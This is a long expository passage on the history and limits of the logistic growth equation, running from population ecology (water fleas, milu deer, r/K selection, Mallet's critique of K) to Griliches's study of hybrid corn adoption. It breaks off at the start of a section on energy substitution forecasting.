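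Around 1950 the biologist James Sang questioned whether the fly experiments supported the logistic equation. Although the size of the bottle was constant, the food supply was not, because fruit flies eat the yeast that grows on the medium, and the yeast population changes in amount and quality as the culture ages. Pearl had also counted only the adults, although the larvae do much of the feeding and therefore much of the crowding. A fly takes more than a week to develop from egg to adult, so the number of adults on any day reflects how crowded the bottle was when they were larvae, a delay that the equation leaves out. Together, these processes could produce an S-curve in the adult counts without the mechanism that the equation describes.

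In 1963 the ecologist F. E. Smith tested the brake on growth more directly by looking at how the relative growth rate of the water flea *Daphnia magna* changed with population density. On a logistic curve, the rate should fall in a straight line as density rises. Smith found that it fell steeply while the population was sparse and more gently as it approached the ceiling.

He explained the bend by considering what the animals do with their food. Suppose that food arrives at a constant rate, just enough to maintain a population of K. Keeping one unit of population alive uses c units of food per day, and adding a new unit uses one more. A growing population Y then consumes cY + dY/dt, out of a supply of cK. If the relative growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the supply in use, then

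(1/Y) dY/dt = r[1 − (cY + dY/dt)/(cK)]

The growth rate now appears on both sides, because growth itself uses food. Collecting the terms gives

(1/Y) dY/dt = r(K − Y)/[K + (r/c)Y]

When r is much smaller than c, growth takes little of the food and the equation is nearly logistic. When r equals c, the relative growth rate at half the ceiling is a third of r instead of half, and the inflection point is at 41% of the ceiling. A fast-growing animal should therefore depart from the logistic curve more than a slow-growing one. Smith's extra constant, unlike an added exponent, has a biological meaning, and an experimenter can measure it separately.

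### Density dependence in yearly counts

Records of wild populations rarely show a whole S-curve, because most populations have lived in the same place for a long time and their yearly counts go up and down. Ecologists therefore look for density dependence, the tendency of the relative growth rate to change with population size. The idea comes from work on insect pests. In 1911 the entomologists Leland Howard and W. F. Fiske distinguished causes of death that affect a constant percentage of insects from those that affect a larger percentage when there are more insects. According to Egerton, the terms "density-independent" and "density-dependent" date from a 1935 paper by Harry Smith, who applied them respectively to weather and to living causes such as parasites.

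To make the usual estimate, an ecologist calculates the relative growth over each year, ln(N₂/N₁), where N₁ is that year's count and N₂ is the next year's. The ecologist then plots these values against N₁ and fits a line. If growth is logistic, the line slopes down, meeting the vertical axis at r and crossing zero at K. Fitting Gilpin and Ayala's theta-logistic equation instead allows the line to bend. If its exponent θ is below 1, the line falls steeply and then flattens, as in Smith's *Daphnia* results.

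In 2005, Richard Sibly and colleagues fitted the theta-logistic to 1,780 series of counts of mammals, birds, fish and insects. In all four groups, relative growth typically fell quickly as a population began to increase and then levelled out, which means that θ was mostly below 1. If that is right, the logistic equation errs in the same direction for most wild animals. Many populations would also spend much of their time above their ceilings, because relative growth there would be only slightly negative and their numbers would fall slowly.

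Critics soon replied that the counts could not support such a conclusion. One problem is that most series come from populations already near their ceilings. If N = K(1 + x), where x is a small fraction, the theta-logistic growth rate, r[1 − (N/K)^θ], is approximately −rθx, so the product of r and θ can be estimated from the data, but hardly either one separately. For example, r = 0.2 with θ = 1 and r = 1 with θ = 0.2 give relative growth rates of 0.040 and 0.044 a year at 20% below the ceiling, and −0.040 and −0.037 at 20% above it. No ordinary wildlife count could distinguish them. The rates differ much more at a tenth of the ceiling, where they are 0.18 and 0.37, but few series contain such low numbers.

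In 2010 Clark and colleagues concluded that the theta-logistic was unreliable for most census records for this reason. Knowledge from outside the counts, such as the birth rate, can help ecologists reject some combinations of parameter values. With r = 1, for instance, an uncrowded population almost triples in a year, which is impossible for a deer that bears one fawn at a time.

Counting error can cause a different problem, by making density dependence appear where none exists. If a population has exactly 100 animals every year but observers count it with some error, a count of 80 or 120 will probably be followed by one nearer 100. A next count of exactly 100 would give an apparent growth rate of +0.22 after the low count and −0.18 after the high one. Plotted against the first count, these rates slope downwards and cross zero at 100, as if crowding were limiting the population to that size.

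Counting error alone can produce both apparent density dependence and the kind of curve that Sibly and colleagues reported. In the false relationship, the expected growth rate after a count of N is roughly ln(100/N), which is the Gompertz brake, the extreme case in which θ approaches zero. Their finding may still hold for many species, and Smith's laboratory work gives a reason to expect it in some. But having 1,780 series does not make the finding secure if most of them share the same bias. To separate real changes from errors, ecologists need repeated counts in the same year or some other estimate of how accurate each count is.

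There may also be no single relationship to find. Egerton quotes a 2011 textbook's conclusion that a population "is regulated at some times, and not at others", in which case a fitted line averages over the years with regulation and the years without it.

### Recent uses: foraging models and the milu deer

Calvo-Monge, Espinoza and colleagues (2025), in *The interplay between foraging choices and population growth dynamics*, started from the logistic equation and simulated animals that decide each day how long to search for food. Crowding lowers their chance of finding any, so they search longer and have less energy left for breeding. The growth rate r, a constant in the original equation, is proportional to that energy in the model, so it changes as the population grows.

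Their simulated populations generally grew more slowly than in the ordinary logistic model. They could also approach similar ceilings along quite different paths, depending on how strongly crowding changed the animals' behaviour. The simulation used no field counts, but it suggests that a population's final size is a poor guide to how it grew.

The milu, or Père David's deer, of Dongting Lake in southern China are a wild population in the early part of its growth. The species had disappeared from the wild. In 1998 a flood on the Yangtze broke the fence of a reserve, 23 deer swam across the river, and some of them settled by the lake. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *Population Dynamics and Conservation Implications of the Naturally Rewilded Milu Deer* that winter counts rose from 27 in 2006 to 400 in 2025. The increase includes 26 deer that conservationists released in 2016 and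 2020, and their descendants. The managers want to know how many deer the wetland can hold, because further releases would be unwise near that limit.

Zhou and colleagues first compared eight curves. The exponential and the logistic tied for first, with identical statistics to the last printed digit. This is probably because SPSS, the program they used, gives its logistic curve an infinite ceiling unless the user enters one, which makes the curve an exponential. If so, this comparison provided no evidence of a ceiling.

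They then estimated K by Bayesian inference, which starts from a range of possible values and weights each by how well it fits the data. They allowed K to lie between 500 and 1,000. The average estimate was 905 deer, with a 95% interval from 730 to 997. The top of that interval is almost at their upper limit, so the counts did little to rule out higher values of K. A least-squares fit gave 984, but another constant in that fit stopped at a boundary they had set partly from the Bayesian result. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the second estimate is not an independent check and that K is "weakly identifiable". They recommend treating it as a preliminary guide.

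The logistic curve did have smaller errors than the exponential in their final comparison, and average yearly growth fell from 19% in the first decade to 14% in the second. That could be an early sign of crowding, although the uncertainties of the two averages overlap. The latest count, 400 deer in 2025, is evidence against crowding because it is well above the fitted logistic curve's value of about 363. In 2020, the survey also expanded to three more reserves and began using drones. Better coverage would raise the later counts and could hide a slowdown.

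Floods drown some deer and leave the rest with less land. From 2016 to 2023, years with more flooding had fewer deer (a correlation of −0.89), but over the full twenty years the correlation was only −0.08. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the releases and to raised refuges that opened in 2024. However, they tested nine overlapping periods and only two gave a statistically significant result, so the flood effect is uncertain too. If it is real, the ceiling varies from year to year with the water level.

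So far, the logistic fit has contributed an estimated growth rate of about 0.16 a year for an uncrowded herd and a forecast that later counts can test. Starting from 400 deer in 2025, the fitted curve gives about 570 in 2030, while exponential growth at 0.13 a year, the rate Zhou and colleagues estimated, gives about 770.

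## Why ecologists kept the logistic after it failed as a law

The American census, Feller's rival curves and Smith's water fleas had counted against Pearl's law long before anyone fitted a logistic curve to the milu deer. Ecologists kept the equation anyway, and Kingsland's 1982 article is about why it persisted. *Modeling Nature* (Kingsland 1995) covers two generations of population ecologists up to 1970, with special attention to the tension between field biologists' descriptive studies and later mathematical models. In Kingsland's account, the curve survived partly because Pearl promoted it energetically and partly because Pearl's critics made a concession.

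### Pearl's campaign and the critics' concession

Pearl knew that scientists had forgotten Verhulst's work for most of a century, and he did not want his own to be forgotten too. *Pearl's Prophetic Curve*, a 2026 conference paper, describes how he presented the curve as a forecasting tool when city planners, companies and the federal government wanted population forecasts.

Pearl also helped several of the people who brought the equation into ecology. One was Alfred Lotka, who had trained in physics and chemistry and hoped to found a "physical biology" on their principles. As Kingsland recounts in *Alfred J. Lotka and the origins of theoretical population ecology* (2015), Lotka worked in isolation and with little recognition until Pearl noticed his articles in 1920. Pearl sent Lotka's papers to a leading journal and invited him to Johns Hopkins, where Lotka wrote *Elements of Physical Biology*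 (1925) in Pearl's laboratory. Pearl later found an American publisher for Gause's book. Thomas Park, another ecologist, held a fellowship with Pearl before returning to Chicago. There, according to Blomquist (2007), he and two colleagues spent more than a decade writing a textbook. Mallet notes that the book, published in 1949, strongly promoted both Gause's work and the logistic equation.

In 1925 the statistician Edwin Wilson, one of Pearl's critics, fitted Pearl's equation to Canadian data and got an infinite population by 2012. But Kingsland found that most of Pearl's opponents objected to the claim that the curve was a law. They agreed that it was a convenient description, because a short verbal argument leads to the equation and each of its terms has an obvious biological meaning. Their long dispute with Pearl also produced a large literature that made the curve better known. In the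 1930s, ecologists who wanted to study changing populations mathematically adopted it as a description, and fisheries scientists made particular use of it.

The critics had therefore defeated Pearl's law but had given biologists little reason to stop using the equation. The model was refractory in the sense that the objections, though often correct, applied to a claim that its later users did not need.

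### Lotka's derivation

Lotka gave the equation a justification that required neither a census nor an analogy with chemistry. He started from the assumption that a population's growth rate depends only on its present size, through some unknown function F:

dY/dt = F(Y)

A Taylor series writes a smooth function as a sum of powers, so near Y = 0

F(Y) = a₀ + a₁Y + a₂Y² + a₃Y³ + …

A population of zero cannot grow, so a₀ = 0. If the series stopped at a₁Y, growth would be exponential and would never end. But there must be some upper limit, a second value of Y at which F is zero. The shortest series that allows one stops at Y², with a₁ positive and a₂ negative. Writing r for a₁ and −α for a₂ gives

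dY/dt = rY − αY²

This is the logistic equation, with K = r/α. Lotka solved it by the method he used for systems of many species, which was to try a sum of exponentials:

Y = G₁e^(rt) + G₂e^(2rt) + G₃e^(3rt) + …

Substituting this into the equation and matching the terms gives G₂ = −G₁²/K and G₃ = G₁³/K². Each term equals the previous one multiplied by −G₁e^(rt)/K, so this is a geometric series, and its sum is

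Y = G₁e^(rt) / [1 + G₁e^(rt)/K]

If we divide the top and bottom of this fraction by G₁e^(rt)/K, we get the usual formula for the logistic curve. The first term of the series is unlimited exponential growth, and the later terms correct for crowding. The series converges only before the inflection point, where G₁e^(rt) reaches K, but the formula for its sum still solves the equation beyond that point.

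The derivation shows that the logistic is the simplest equation of its kind, a much weaker claim than Pearl's. It gives no reason to think that the discarded terms are small. A Taylor series about zero is most reliable near zero, and the ceiling may be far from zero. For instance, the Bertalanffy–Richards equation with β = 2 meets all of Lotka's requirements, yet its series is rY − rY³/K², with no Y² term.

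Stopping at Y² also makes two rates equal that could differ in a real population. A logistic population first grows at the relative rate r and, near its ceiling, closes the remaining gap at the same rate. On a Bertalanffy–Richards curve, the gap closes at βr. Lotka seems to have understood how little the derivation guaranteed. He repeated the forecast of 197 million Americans but warned readers to treat it with reserve, since nobody knew what physical factors would impose the limit.

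### Two competing species

The equation became more useful once theorists could add a second species to it. The Italian physicist Vito Volterra became interested in ecology in the 1920s, when his daughter's fiancé asked him to analyse changes in the fish populations of the Adriatic during and after the First World War. Working independently of Pearl, he used the logistic equation to build a model of two species that compete. Gause later popularized a version written with K:

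dY₁/dt = r₁Y₁[1 − (Y₁ + γ₁₂Y₂)/K₁]

dY₂/dt = r₂Y₂[1 − (Y₂ + γ₂₁Y₁)/K₂]

Each species has its own initial growth rate and ceiling. The competition coefficient γ₁₂ measures how much one individual of species 2 slows the growth of species 1, compared with one more individual of species 1. If γ₁₂ = 0.5, two individuals of species 2 slow species 1 as much as one more of its own. If both coefficients are zero, the equations separate into two ordinary logistics.

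If species 2 has reached its ceiling when a few individuals of species 1 arrive, species 1 can increase if K₁ is greater than γ₁₂K₂. Likewise, species 2 can invade an established population of species 1 if K₂ is greater than γ₂₁K₁. When both conditions hold, the two species coexist. When only one holds, the species that can invade eliminates the other, and when neither does, the outcome depends on the starting numbers.

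Suppose species 1 has a ceiling of 100 and species 2 has a ceiling of 80. If both competition coefficients are 0.5, each species can invade the other, and the populations settle at 80 and 40. If both are 1.1, species 1 always wins. If both are 1.5, neither can invade the other.

Gause's experiments with these equations drew many ecologists to mathematical work for the first time. They also brought attention to the competitive exclusion principle, which holds that two species with the same needs cannot live together indefinitely. Critics called the principle circular, because ecologists can always credit coexistence to some undiscovered difference in needs. Kingsland defends it as a guide to research. When two similar species live together, the principle leads ecologists to look for the difference, and they often find that the species divide resources in some subtle way.

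A similar defence applies to the logistic equation. It assumes that growth per individual falls in a straight line as population density rises, and Smith needed that line as a baseline to learn how water fleas departed from it. The equation is also easy to solve and extend. Mallet, one of its sharpest recent critics, still recommends it as a first approximation when populations grow little in each generation, especially near equilibrium, and as a base to which theorists can add delays, life stages or a curved relationship between density and growth.

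### r-selection and K-selection

In 1967 the ecologists Robert MacArthur and Edward O. Wilson used the equation's two constants in evolutionary theory. They reasoned that natural selection in an uncrowded place favours organisms with a high r, which turn plentiful food into many offspring, even if they waste some of it. Selection in a crowded place favours organisms with a high K, which can replace themselves on very little food. They called these r-selection and K-selection, and assumed that raising one constant usually lowers the other.

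Eric Pianka extended this in 1970 to a classification of ways of life. In his scheme, r-selected species breed early, have many small offspring and die young, while K-selected species live longer and have a few large offspring late. The scheme became one of the best-known ideas in ecology, although the logistic equation contains no ages and so cannot represent early or late breeding.

Laboratory tests often failed to find the trade-off between r and K. Leo Luckinbill kept some populations of the bacterium *E. coli* crowded and repeatedly diluted others so that they never stopped growing. The crowded populations ended with both higher K and higher r, although they should have gained K at the expense of r. In *Paramecium*, selection for fast growth at low density also raised K. Laurence Mueller and Francisco Ayala did find a slight trade-off in fruit flies, with populations doing somewhat better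 at the density they were accustomed to. But when they compared separate inbred lines, the ones that grew well at low density generally grew well at high density too.

Mallet found it astonishing that a 2010 volume marking the anniversary of MacArthur and Wilson's book left out r/K selection altogether. *Toxin–antitoxins and sigma factors may optimize the fitness of free-living bacteria*, a 2025 microbiology paper, still uses the theory and defines K as the maximum population that an environment can support.

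### Mallet's case against K

Mallet blames much of this confusion on the way ecologists write the equation. Pearl and Gause used K partly because it suited their fitting method: they estimated the final level first, then fitted a straight line to find r. Eugene Odum's 1953 textbook identified that level with carrying capacity, a term range managers had used for the number of animals a pasture could support. Readers came to think of K as a property of the environment that an animal's birth and death rates could not affect.

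Counting births and deaths leads to a different picture. Let b and d be the birth and death rates per head in an uncrowded population, and let each added individual reduce the difference between them by α. Then

(1/Y) dY/dt = (b − d) − αY

so r = b − d and K = (b − d)/α. With b = 0.5 and d = 0.2 per year and α = 0.003, r is 0.3 and the ceiling is 100. Now suppose that trappers, or a pollutant, kill an extra tenth of the population each year, whatever its size. The crowding effect α stays the same, but r falls to 0.2 and K falls to 67.

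In 1992 the ecologist Lev Ginzburg put a similar case to his colleagues and guessed that most would expect the population to reach the same final size, only more slowly. The logistic equation gives a different final size. Ginzburg trusted the intuition over the equation and called the logistic "one of the greatest disservices to theoretical ecology". Mallet replies that the intuition is wrong because it treats K as a fixed limit. The population stops growing when births balance deaths, so extra deaths change the size at which it stops.

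K depends on the birth and death rates even when the number of places to live is fixed. Suppose there are 100 nest boxes, each of which can hold one female. Every newborn flies to a random box and survives only if the box is empty, which happens with probability 1 − Y/100. The growth rate per head is then b(1 − Y/100) − d, which again gives a logistic. With the same birth and death rates as before, the population levels off at 60, leaving 40 boxes empty, because deaths keep vacating boxes and newborns often choose occupied ones. If the death rate rises to 0.3, the population levels off at 40.

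Mallet also cites evidence from real populations. In 2005 Jan Hendriks and colleagues combined 128 studies of aquatic species exposed to toxic chemicals and compared the proportional changes in r and K. The fitted line had a slope of 0.94, close to the slope of 1 expected if K falls in proportion to r. The relation explained only about half the variation, but a K independent of r would have given no such pattern. The relation also suggests why Luckinbill's trade-off did not appear. If K = r/α, anything that raises r also raises K unless it makes crowding worse.

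*Rethinking the logistic model*, an ecologist's blog post, describes how this error caused problems for Trevor Hefley, who was fitting the K form to counts of bobwhite, a North American quail. Hefley wanted to detect the threshold at which a population can no longer sustain itself. Near that threshold, r and K shrink together, so it makes little sense to treat them as separate quantities.

Past the threshold, the K form can give absurd results. Since α = r/K, a negative r combined with a positive K makes α negative, and crowding then helps the population grow. With r = −0.1 per year and K = 100, a population of 150 starts by growing at 7.5 individuals a year and becomes infinite after eleven years. Mallet links Wilson's infinite Canada to this paradox. If α stays at +0.001 instead, the same population starts by shrinking at 37.5 individuals a year. Requiring α to be positive prevents the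 paradox, but a forecaster has to impose that requirement in either notation.

For competing species, the equations without K are

(1/Y₁) dY₁/dt = r₁ − α₁₁Y₁ − α₁₂Y₂

(1/Y₂) dY₂/dt = r₂ − α₂₂Y₂ − α₂₁Y₁

where α₁₂ is the effect of species 2 on species 1, and γ₁₂ in the earlier version equals α₁₂/α₁₁. Species 1 can now invade if r₁/α₁₂ is greater than r₂/α₂₂, so growth rates plainly matter. In the K version they seem not to, because r₁ and r₂ are missing from the conditions for invasion.

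Mallet had been puzzled by two very similar *Heliconius* butterflies in Ecuador that replace each other across a strip about five kilometres wide, one in dry forest and the other in wet. They eat the same host plants, which grow on both sides. If the two species have equal ceilings and compete equally, the K equations give neither an advantage anywhere. The other version can explain the pattern simply if each species has a higher r in its own kind of forest.

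Mallet also thinks the K form prolonged a dispute that ran from about 1950 to 1980 over what controls animal numbers. Herbert Andrewartha and Charles Birch, who studied Australian insects, emphasized climate, while Alexander Nicholson emphasized competition. With K = r/α, both sides can be right. A drought that kills a constant share of grasshoppers lowers r, and therefore also lowers K, the population size at which crowding stops growth.

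The argument against K is convincing, but r and α are not always independent either. In the nest-box model α equals b/100, so a change in the birth rate alters both. If b falls from 0.5 to 0.25 while d stays at 0.2, r drops to a sixth but K only to a third. K is also proportional to r only if growth per head falls linearly as the population rises. With β = 2, extra deaths that cut r by a third would lower K by only 18%.

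Ecologists had made parts of this argument many times before. In *Why not teach ecology using the simpler Verhulst form*, Mallet admits he thought his research was original until, on sabbatical in 2008–09, he found a little-cited 1976 paper by Peter Smouse. Andrewartha and Birch had set out the α form in 1954, in a passage that few people read. The model survived these criticisms mainly because hardly anyone had noticed them, and textbooks kept using K.

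### Usefulness and refutation

The logistic survived because it was useful and because its users stopped making claims that data could refute, but these explanations apply to different versions of it. The American census contradicted Pearl's law, and Pearl could defend it only by allowing for new curves. The narrower claim that a particular population's per-capita growth rate falls linearly as the population grows is easy to test, and it proved false for Smith's *Daphnia*.

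A poor fit does not rule out the equation as a starting assumption, because an ecologist can add a delay or a curved brake and keep using it. *When Logic Fails Ecology*, a 2008 article, observes that biologists still often cite the logistic as an example of an ecological law and argues that it is a poor candidate. But a starting assumption only has to lead to questions that observations can answer, as the competition equations did when they prompted ecologists to study how similar species share their food. Usefulness therefore better explains why ecologists wanted the equation, and Pearl's promotion helps explain why they chose this one over other simple curves.

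The logistic's immunity to disproof did harm when ecologists forgot that they had only assumed the equation. They treated K, the carrying capacity, as a real limit that they could measure once and rely on, and they built the theory of r- and K-selection on it. The same danger is more serious in forecasting, because an ecologist can learn from a population that misses its predicted ceiling, but a planner may already have spent money building for that ceiling.

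## Hybrid corn in the American states

Economists used the logistic curve as a convenient description, much as ecologists did after Pearl. In *Hybrid Corn*, Zvi Griliches (1957) called his growth curves a "summary device", perhaps a little more sophisticated than an average. He chose the logistic over the cumulative normal curve because the two are almost identical over most of their range and the logistic is easier to fit. The work was his doctoral thesis at the University of Chicago, and he presented it to other economists in an *Econometrica* article the same year. He wanted to know why farmers in some states had switched to hybrid seed so much earlier and faster than farmers in others.

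Breeders make hybrid corn by self-pollinating plants for several generations, which produces weak but uniform lines, and then crossing unrelated lines, which restores vigour. The best crosses yielded about 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn. Farmers had to buy new seed every year, because grain saved from a hybrid crop loses much of this advantage. Each hybrid also grows well only in certain conditions, so breeders had to develop new ones for each region's growing season, soils and pests. Griliches therefore called hybrid corn the invention of a method of inventing. Farmers in Georgia could not adopt it until someone had bred a hybrid that grew well there.

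### Three numbers for each state

Each year the United States Department of Agriculture estimated the share of each state's corn acreage planted with hybrid seed, mainly from questionnaires mailed to farmers. Griliches used these estimates for 31 states and for 132 of the crop reporting districts within them.

He chose each ceiling, K, by eye. He plotted the shares on logistic graph paper, whose scale performs the logit transform, and tried different values of K until the points lay roughly on a straight line. He then dropped the observations below 5% and above 95% of the ceiling, where small errors become large, and fitted a line to the rest by ordinary least squares:

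ln[Y/(K − Y)] = a + rt

Here Y is the share of acreage under hybrids and t is the number of years since 1940. Griliches reported r and K. Instead of a, he reported the "origin", the date at which the fitted line reached 10% of the ceiling. Since ln(0.1/0.9) is about −2.2, the origin is (−2.2 − a)/r.

A logistic curve has no true beginning, so any starting date is a convention. Griliches took the 10% mark as a sign that good hybrids were on sale in commercial quantities. To check this, he searched published yield tests for the first year in which hybrids clearly outyielded ordinary corn in each area. The two dates ranked the areas almost identically (rank correlation 0.93), and the 10% mark came about two years after the yield-test date.

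The table gives his results for five states, along with the 10%-to-90% time that follows from each r.

| State | Date of origin | r per year | Ceiling (% of corn acreage) | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1935.7 | 1.02 | 100 | 4.3 |
| Kansas | 1940.4 | 0.45 | 94 | 9.8 |
| Tennessee | 1942.7 | 0.34 | 80 | 12.9 |
| Louisiana | 1944.9 | 0.45 | 53 | 9.8 |
| Georgia | 1947.9 | 0.50 | 80 | 8.8 |

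Iowa's whole history can be recovered from its three numbers. The origin is 4.34 years before 1940, so a = −2.2 + 1.02 × 4.34 ≈ 2.23, and the curve is

Y = 100/(1 + e^(−(2.23 + 1.02t)))

For 1935, t is −5, the exponent is 2.87 and Y is 5.4%. The curve gives 14% in 1936, 30% in 1937, 55% in 1938, 77% in 1939 and 90% in 1940. The Department's figures were 6% for 1935 and 90% for 1940.

Hybrid corn spread exceptionally fast. In *Time for a Change*, Grubler (1997) collected 265 cases of technological, economic and social change in the United States and found that the climb from 10% to 90% most often took between fifteen and thirty years. Even farmers in Tennessee, the slowest state in the table, made that climb in less time.

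Georgia's curve reached 10% twelve years after Iowa's but took only four and a half years longer to complete its rise from there. Most of Georgia's delay therefore came before its farmers could buy much suitable seed. Griliches thought it made no sense to blame southern farmers for accepting hybrids slowly without considering that they had no satisfactory ones until the mid-1940s.

The straight lines fitted the transformed data very well, with an r² of at least 0.89 in every state and usually above 0.95. This is weak evidence that adoption is logistic, because Griliches had chosen each ceiling to make the points look straight and had left out both ends of the data. The data may also have been smoothed before he received them. The Department's instructions to its state statisticians amounted, in his paraphrase, to "When in doubt, use a growth curve to adjust the data." After reading the statisticians'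 correspondence, however, he concluded that they had relied much more on farmers' answers than on any curve.

### Profit and the size of the market

Griliches then sought to explain the three numbers. He attributed the date of origin to seed companies, which decided where to sell first, and the slope and ceiling to farmers, who decided whether to buy.

A seed company earns more where farmers grow a lot of corn close together. Griliches measured this "market density" by multiplying an area's corn acreage by its ceiling and dividing by its total farmland. Across the 31 states, denser markets tended to get hybrids earlier, but the correlation was only −0.44. The date when neighbouring areas started was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.82. Corn density falls fairly steadily away from the Corn Belt, the main corn-growing region of the Midwest, so he could not easily tell whether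 companies were seeking profit or hybrids were simply spreading outwards.

He tried to separate the two by combining districts that had reached the 10% mark in the same year. Among the sixteen resulting groups, the correlation between density and date strengthened to −0.82, and density still mattered after he allowed for the neighbours' dates. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because grouping places by the outcome under study averages away many of the exceptions. When he instead grouped the districts by the regions that a seed company used for its hybrids, the estimated effect of density was less than twice its standard error.

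Individual cases are more persuasive. Researchers in New York and Connecticut did much of the original work, yet commercial growth began in the heart of the Corn Belt. Southeastern Pennsylvania, where corn was denser than in the surrounding districts, also reached 10% before its neighbours. Executives at the major seed companies told Griliches that market size had been one of their main considerations.

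To explain the slopes, Griliches needed a measure of what farmers stood to gain. If hybrids raise yields by 20%, a field producing 40 bushels an acre gains eight, while one producing 20 gains four. Corn and seed prices differed little between states, so he used the average yield before hybrids to represent profit per acre. He also included the average corn acreage per farm to represent the total gain for a farm. He multiplied each slope by its ceiling, since the same slope means fewer acres switch each year when the ceiling is low.

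Together, the two measures accounted for 66% of the variation in adjusted slopes across the states. In that regression, an extra 20 bushels of pre-hybrid yield was associated with a slope 0.34 higher, and an extra 50 acres of corn per farm with a slope 0.30 higher. For comparison, the adjusted slopes of Iowa and Georgia were 1.02 and 0.40. The results for districts were similar.

The same measures explained about 71% of the variation in the states' ceilings, after a logit transform. Griliches reasoned that where the average gain is small, some farmers gain nothing and never switch. A family that grows corn on its worst land to feed a cow and a few chickens has little use for a bigger harvest. At the district level, the measures explained only 39% of the variation, even with a measure of farm capital added.

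Griliches did much more than fit curves. The logistic equation does not require steep curves where corn yields were already high, so the data could have contradicted his explanation. He also compared 31 curves, whereas Pearl and Reed had tried to establish the cause of American population growth from the shape of a single curve. His comparison would still hold if the true curves were only roughly logistic.

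Griliches's attempt to explain changes within a single state failed. For Kansas, he tried to predict each year's hybrid share from the recent profitability of switching. A simple time trend explained about 90% of the variation, and profitability added only 1 to 4 percentage points. He estimated that the extra spending on seed returned 300 to 1,000%, so the decade Kansas farmers took to switch is puzzling. He suggested that people need time to discover that something has changed, and discover it sooner when the gain is large. His explanation therefore depends partly on learning, which he had no direct measure of.

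### Salesmen and neighbours

Two sociologists, Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross, had already asked Iowa farmers how they learned about hybrid corn. According to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*, the state's Agricultural Experiment Station funded the study in 1942, and Ryan sent Gross, his research assistant, to interview about 300 farmers around Scranton and Grand Junction. In their fullest report, *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities* (1950), they emphasized how much individuals differed. Practically every Iowa farmer was using hybrids little more than ten years after the seed left the experimental stage, but some had started a full decade before others.

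The number of new adopters each year rose and fell roughly like a bell curve, so the running total was S-shaped. Most farmers first heard of the seed from salesmen, but their neighbours did most to persuade them to try it. This may explain the curve, since adoption would start slowly while few farmers could recommend the seed and slow again once few remained to persuade. If each adopter meets other farmers at random and persuades a constant share of the non-adopters they meet, the curve is exactly logistic. Farmers also respond to salesmen and newspapers, which the Bass model adds as a separate influence.

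*How Farm People Accept New Ideas* (1955), an Iowa extension report, put the average delay between hearing of hybrid corn and adopting it at seven years. Farmers hesitated for reasons besides money. Many were proud of their skill at choosing seed from their own crop, which earned them their neighbours' respect, and buying hybrids made that skill useless.

Griliches thought such factors helped determine who in a community switched first but largely cancelled out between regions, so that economic factors explained the broad pattern. He tested one of them, an index of farm families' living standards, and found no significant effect on the slopes. He admitted that "poor people" and "poor corn" were hard to separate, because they tended to occur in the same places.

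The two studies mostly answered different questions. Farmers in two neighbouring Iowa communities had similar land and could expect similar gains, so profit could hardly explain a ten-year gap between them. Friendship and conversation exist in every state, so they do not obviously explain why Iowa's curve was twice as steep as Georgia's.

The way seed was sold complicates this division. In the Corn Belt, salesmen who called on individual farms sold almost 90% of the seed. In the South, where cornfields were small and scattered, farmers had to go to a store. Griliches used this contrast to explain where seed companies went first, but it also matters for the slopes. Large corn farms had more to gain from hybrids and also received more visits from salesmen. He had no data on advertising or sales effort, so some of the effect he attributed to profit may be due to persuasion.

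The economic historian Richard Sutch objected more directly in 2008. He argued that hybrids had no clear economic advantage in 1936 and that a Department of Agriculture campaign better explained their early adoption. The Secretary of Agriculture at the time, Henry Wallace, had founded the first company devoted to hybrid seed. If Sutch is right, profit did not start adoption in Iowa. But Iowa's fitted curve had reached only 14% by 1936, so most of the adoption there came later, and farmers in most other states had barely begun. Publicity about a doubtful advantage would poorly explain the whole national pattern.

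### Ceilings that moved

Griliches wrote in 1957 that his ceilings could change with the profitability of corn, the market for it or the storage available, and that some ceilings in the South seemed to have shifted already. He kept them constant as a first approximation because ceilings that changed were very difficult to handle statistically.

*Hybrid Corn Revisited* (Dixon, 1980) repeated the analysis with later data and better estimation methods, and reassessed how far profit explained the differences between states. Many of the ceilings had changed, and the asymmetric Gompertz curve fit many states better than the logistic. By 1960, farmers were planting about 96% of the nation's corn acreage with hybrids.

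The example in the table below shows how hard it was to foresee this in the 1950s. The first row follows Griliches's curve for Georgia, which has a ceiling of 80%. The second row follows a Gompertz curve with a ceiling of 100%, fitted to the first row's values for 1948–1956. The figures are percentages of corn acreage.

| | 1948 | 1950 | 1952 | 1954 | 1956 | 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, K = 80 | 8.3 | 19.1 | 36.9 | 55.9 | 69.1 | 79.9 |
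| Gompertz, K = 100 | 7.6 | 20.5 | 37.7 | 54.9 | 69.1 | 95.9 |

The two curves differ by at most 1.5 percentage points until 1956, which is probably less than the error in a mail survey that about 70% of farmers did not answer. By 1965 they differ by 16 points. Someone who assumes a logistic shape will straighten the plot by choosing a low ceiling, but would conclude that the curve is asymmetric if they assumed a ceiling of 100% instead.

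Fixing the ceiling at 100% and keeping the logistic does not solve the problem. The transformed points for Georgia then bend downwards, and the best straight line through them has a slope of 0.40 instead of 0.50. Griliches also got 0.40 when he multiplied Georgia's slope by its ceiling. The wrong ceiling may therefore affect his comparison of adoption speeds less than his estimates of final use, at least for states like Georgia.

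A moving ceiling could produce the asymmetry on its own. If farmers who had reasonably refused the earlier hybrids keep adopting better ones as they appear, total adoption continues to rise slowly long after a curve with a fixed ceiling would have levelled off. The total then has the long upper tail of a Gompertz curve, even if adoption within each group of farmers follows a logistic curve.

Griliches replied to Dixon in print and later expressed his own doubts about the model. In the introduction to his collected papers on research and productivity, Griliches (1998) recalled that he had not been "entirely happy" with a curve driven by the passage of time. In an appendix to his thesis, he had explored an alternative in which adoption depends directly on profitability, which rises as hybrids improve and their price falls. This alternative had done so badly on the yearly Kansas data. It explains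 why the ceiling would move, but a forecaster using it would first have to predict the yields and prices of seed not yet bred.

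## World energy: forecasting how one source replaces another

Griliches had to choose a ceiling for every state, and many of those ceilings later moved. When one technology replaces another, a forecaster can try to avoid this problem by measuring the new technology's share of the market, which cannot exceed 100%. *A simple substitution model of technological change* (Fisher and Pry, 1971) built a general forecasting method on this idea. At the end of the 1970s, two researchers in Austria extended it to the world's energy supply and forecast that coal would fade quickly while natural gas became the dominant source. Coal did not fade, and gas has never supplied much more than a quarter of the world's energy.

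### The Fisher–Pry model

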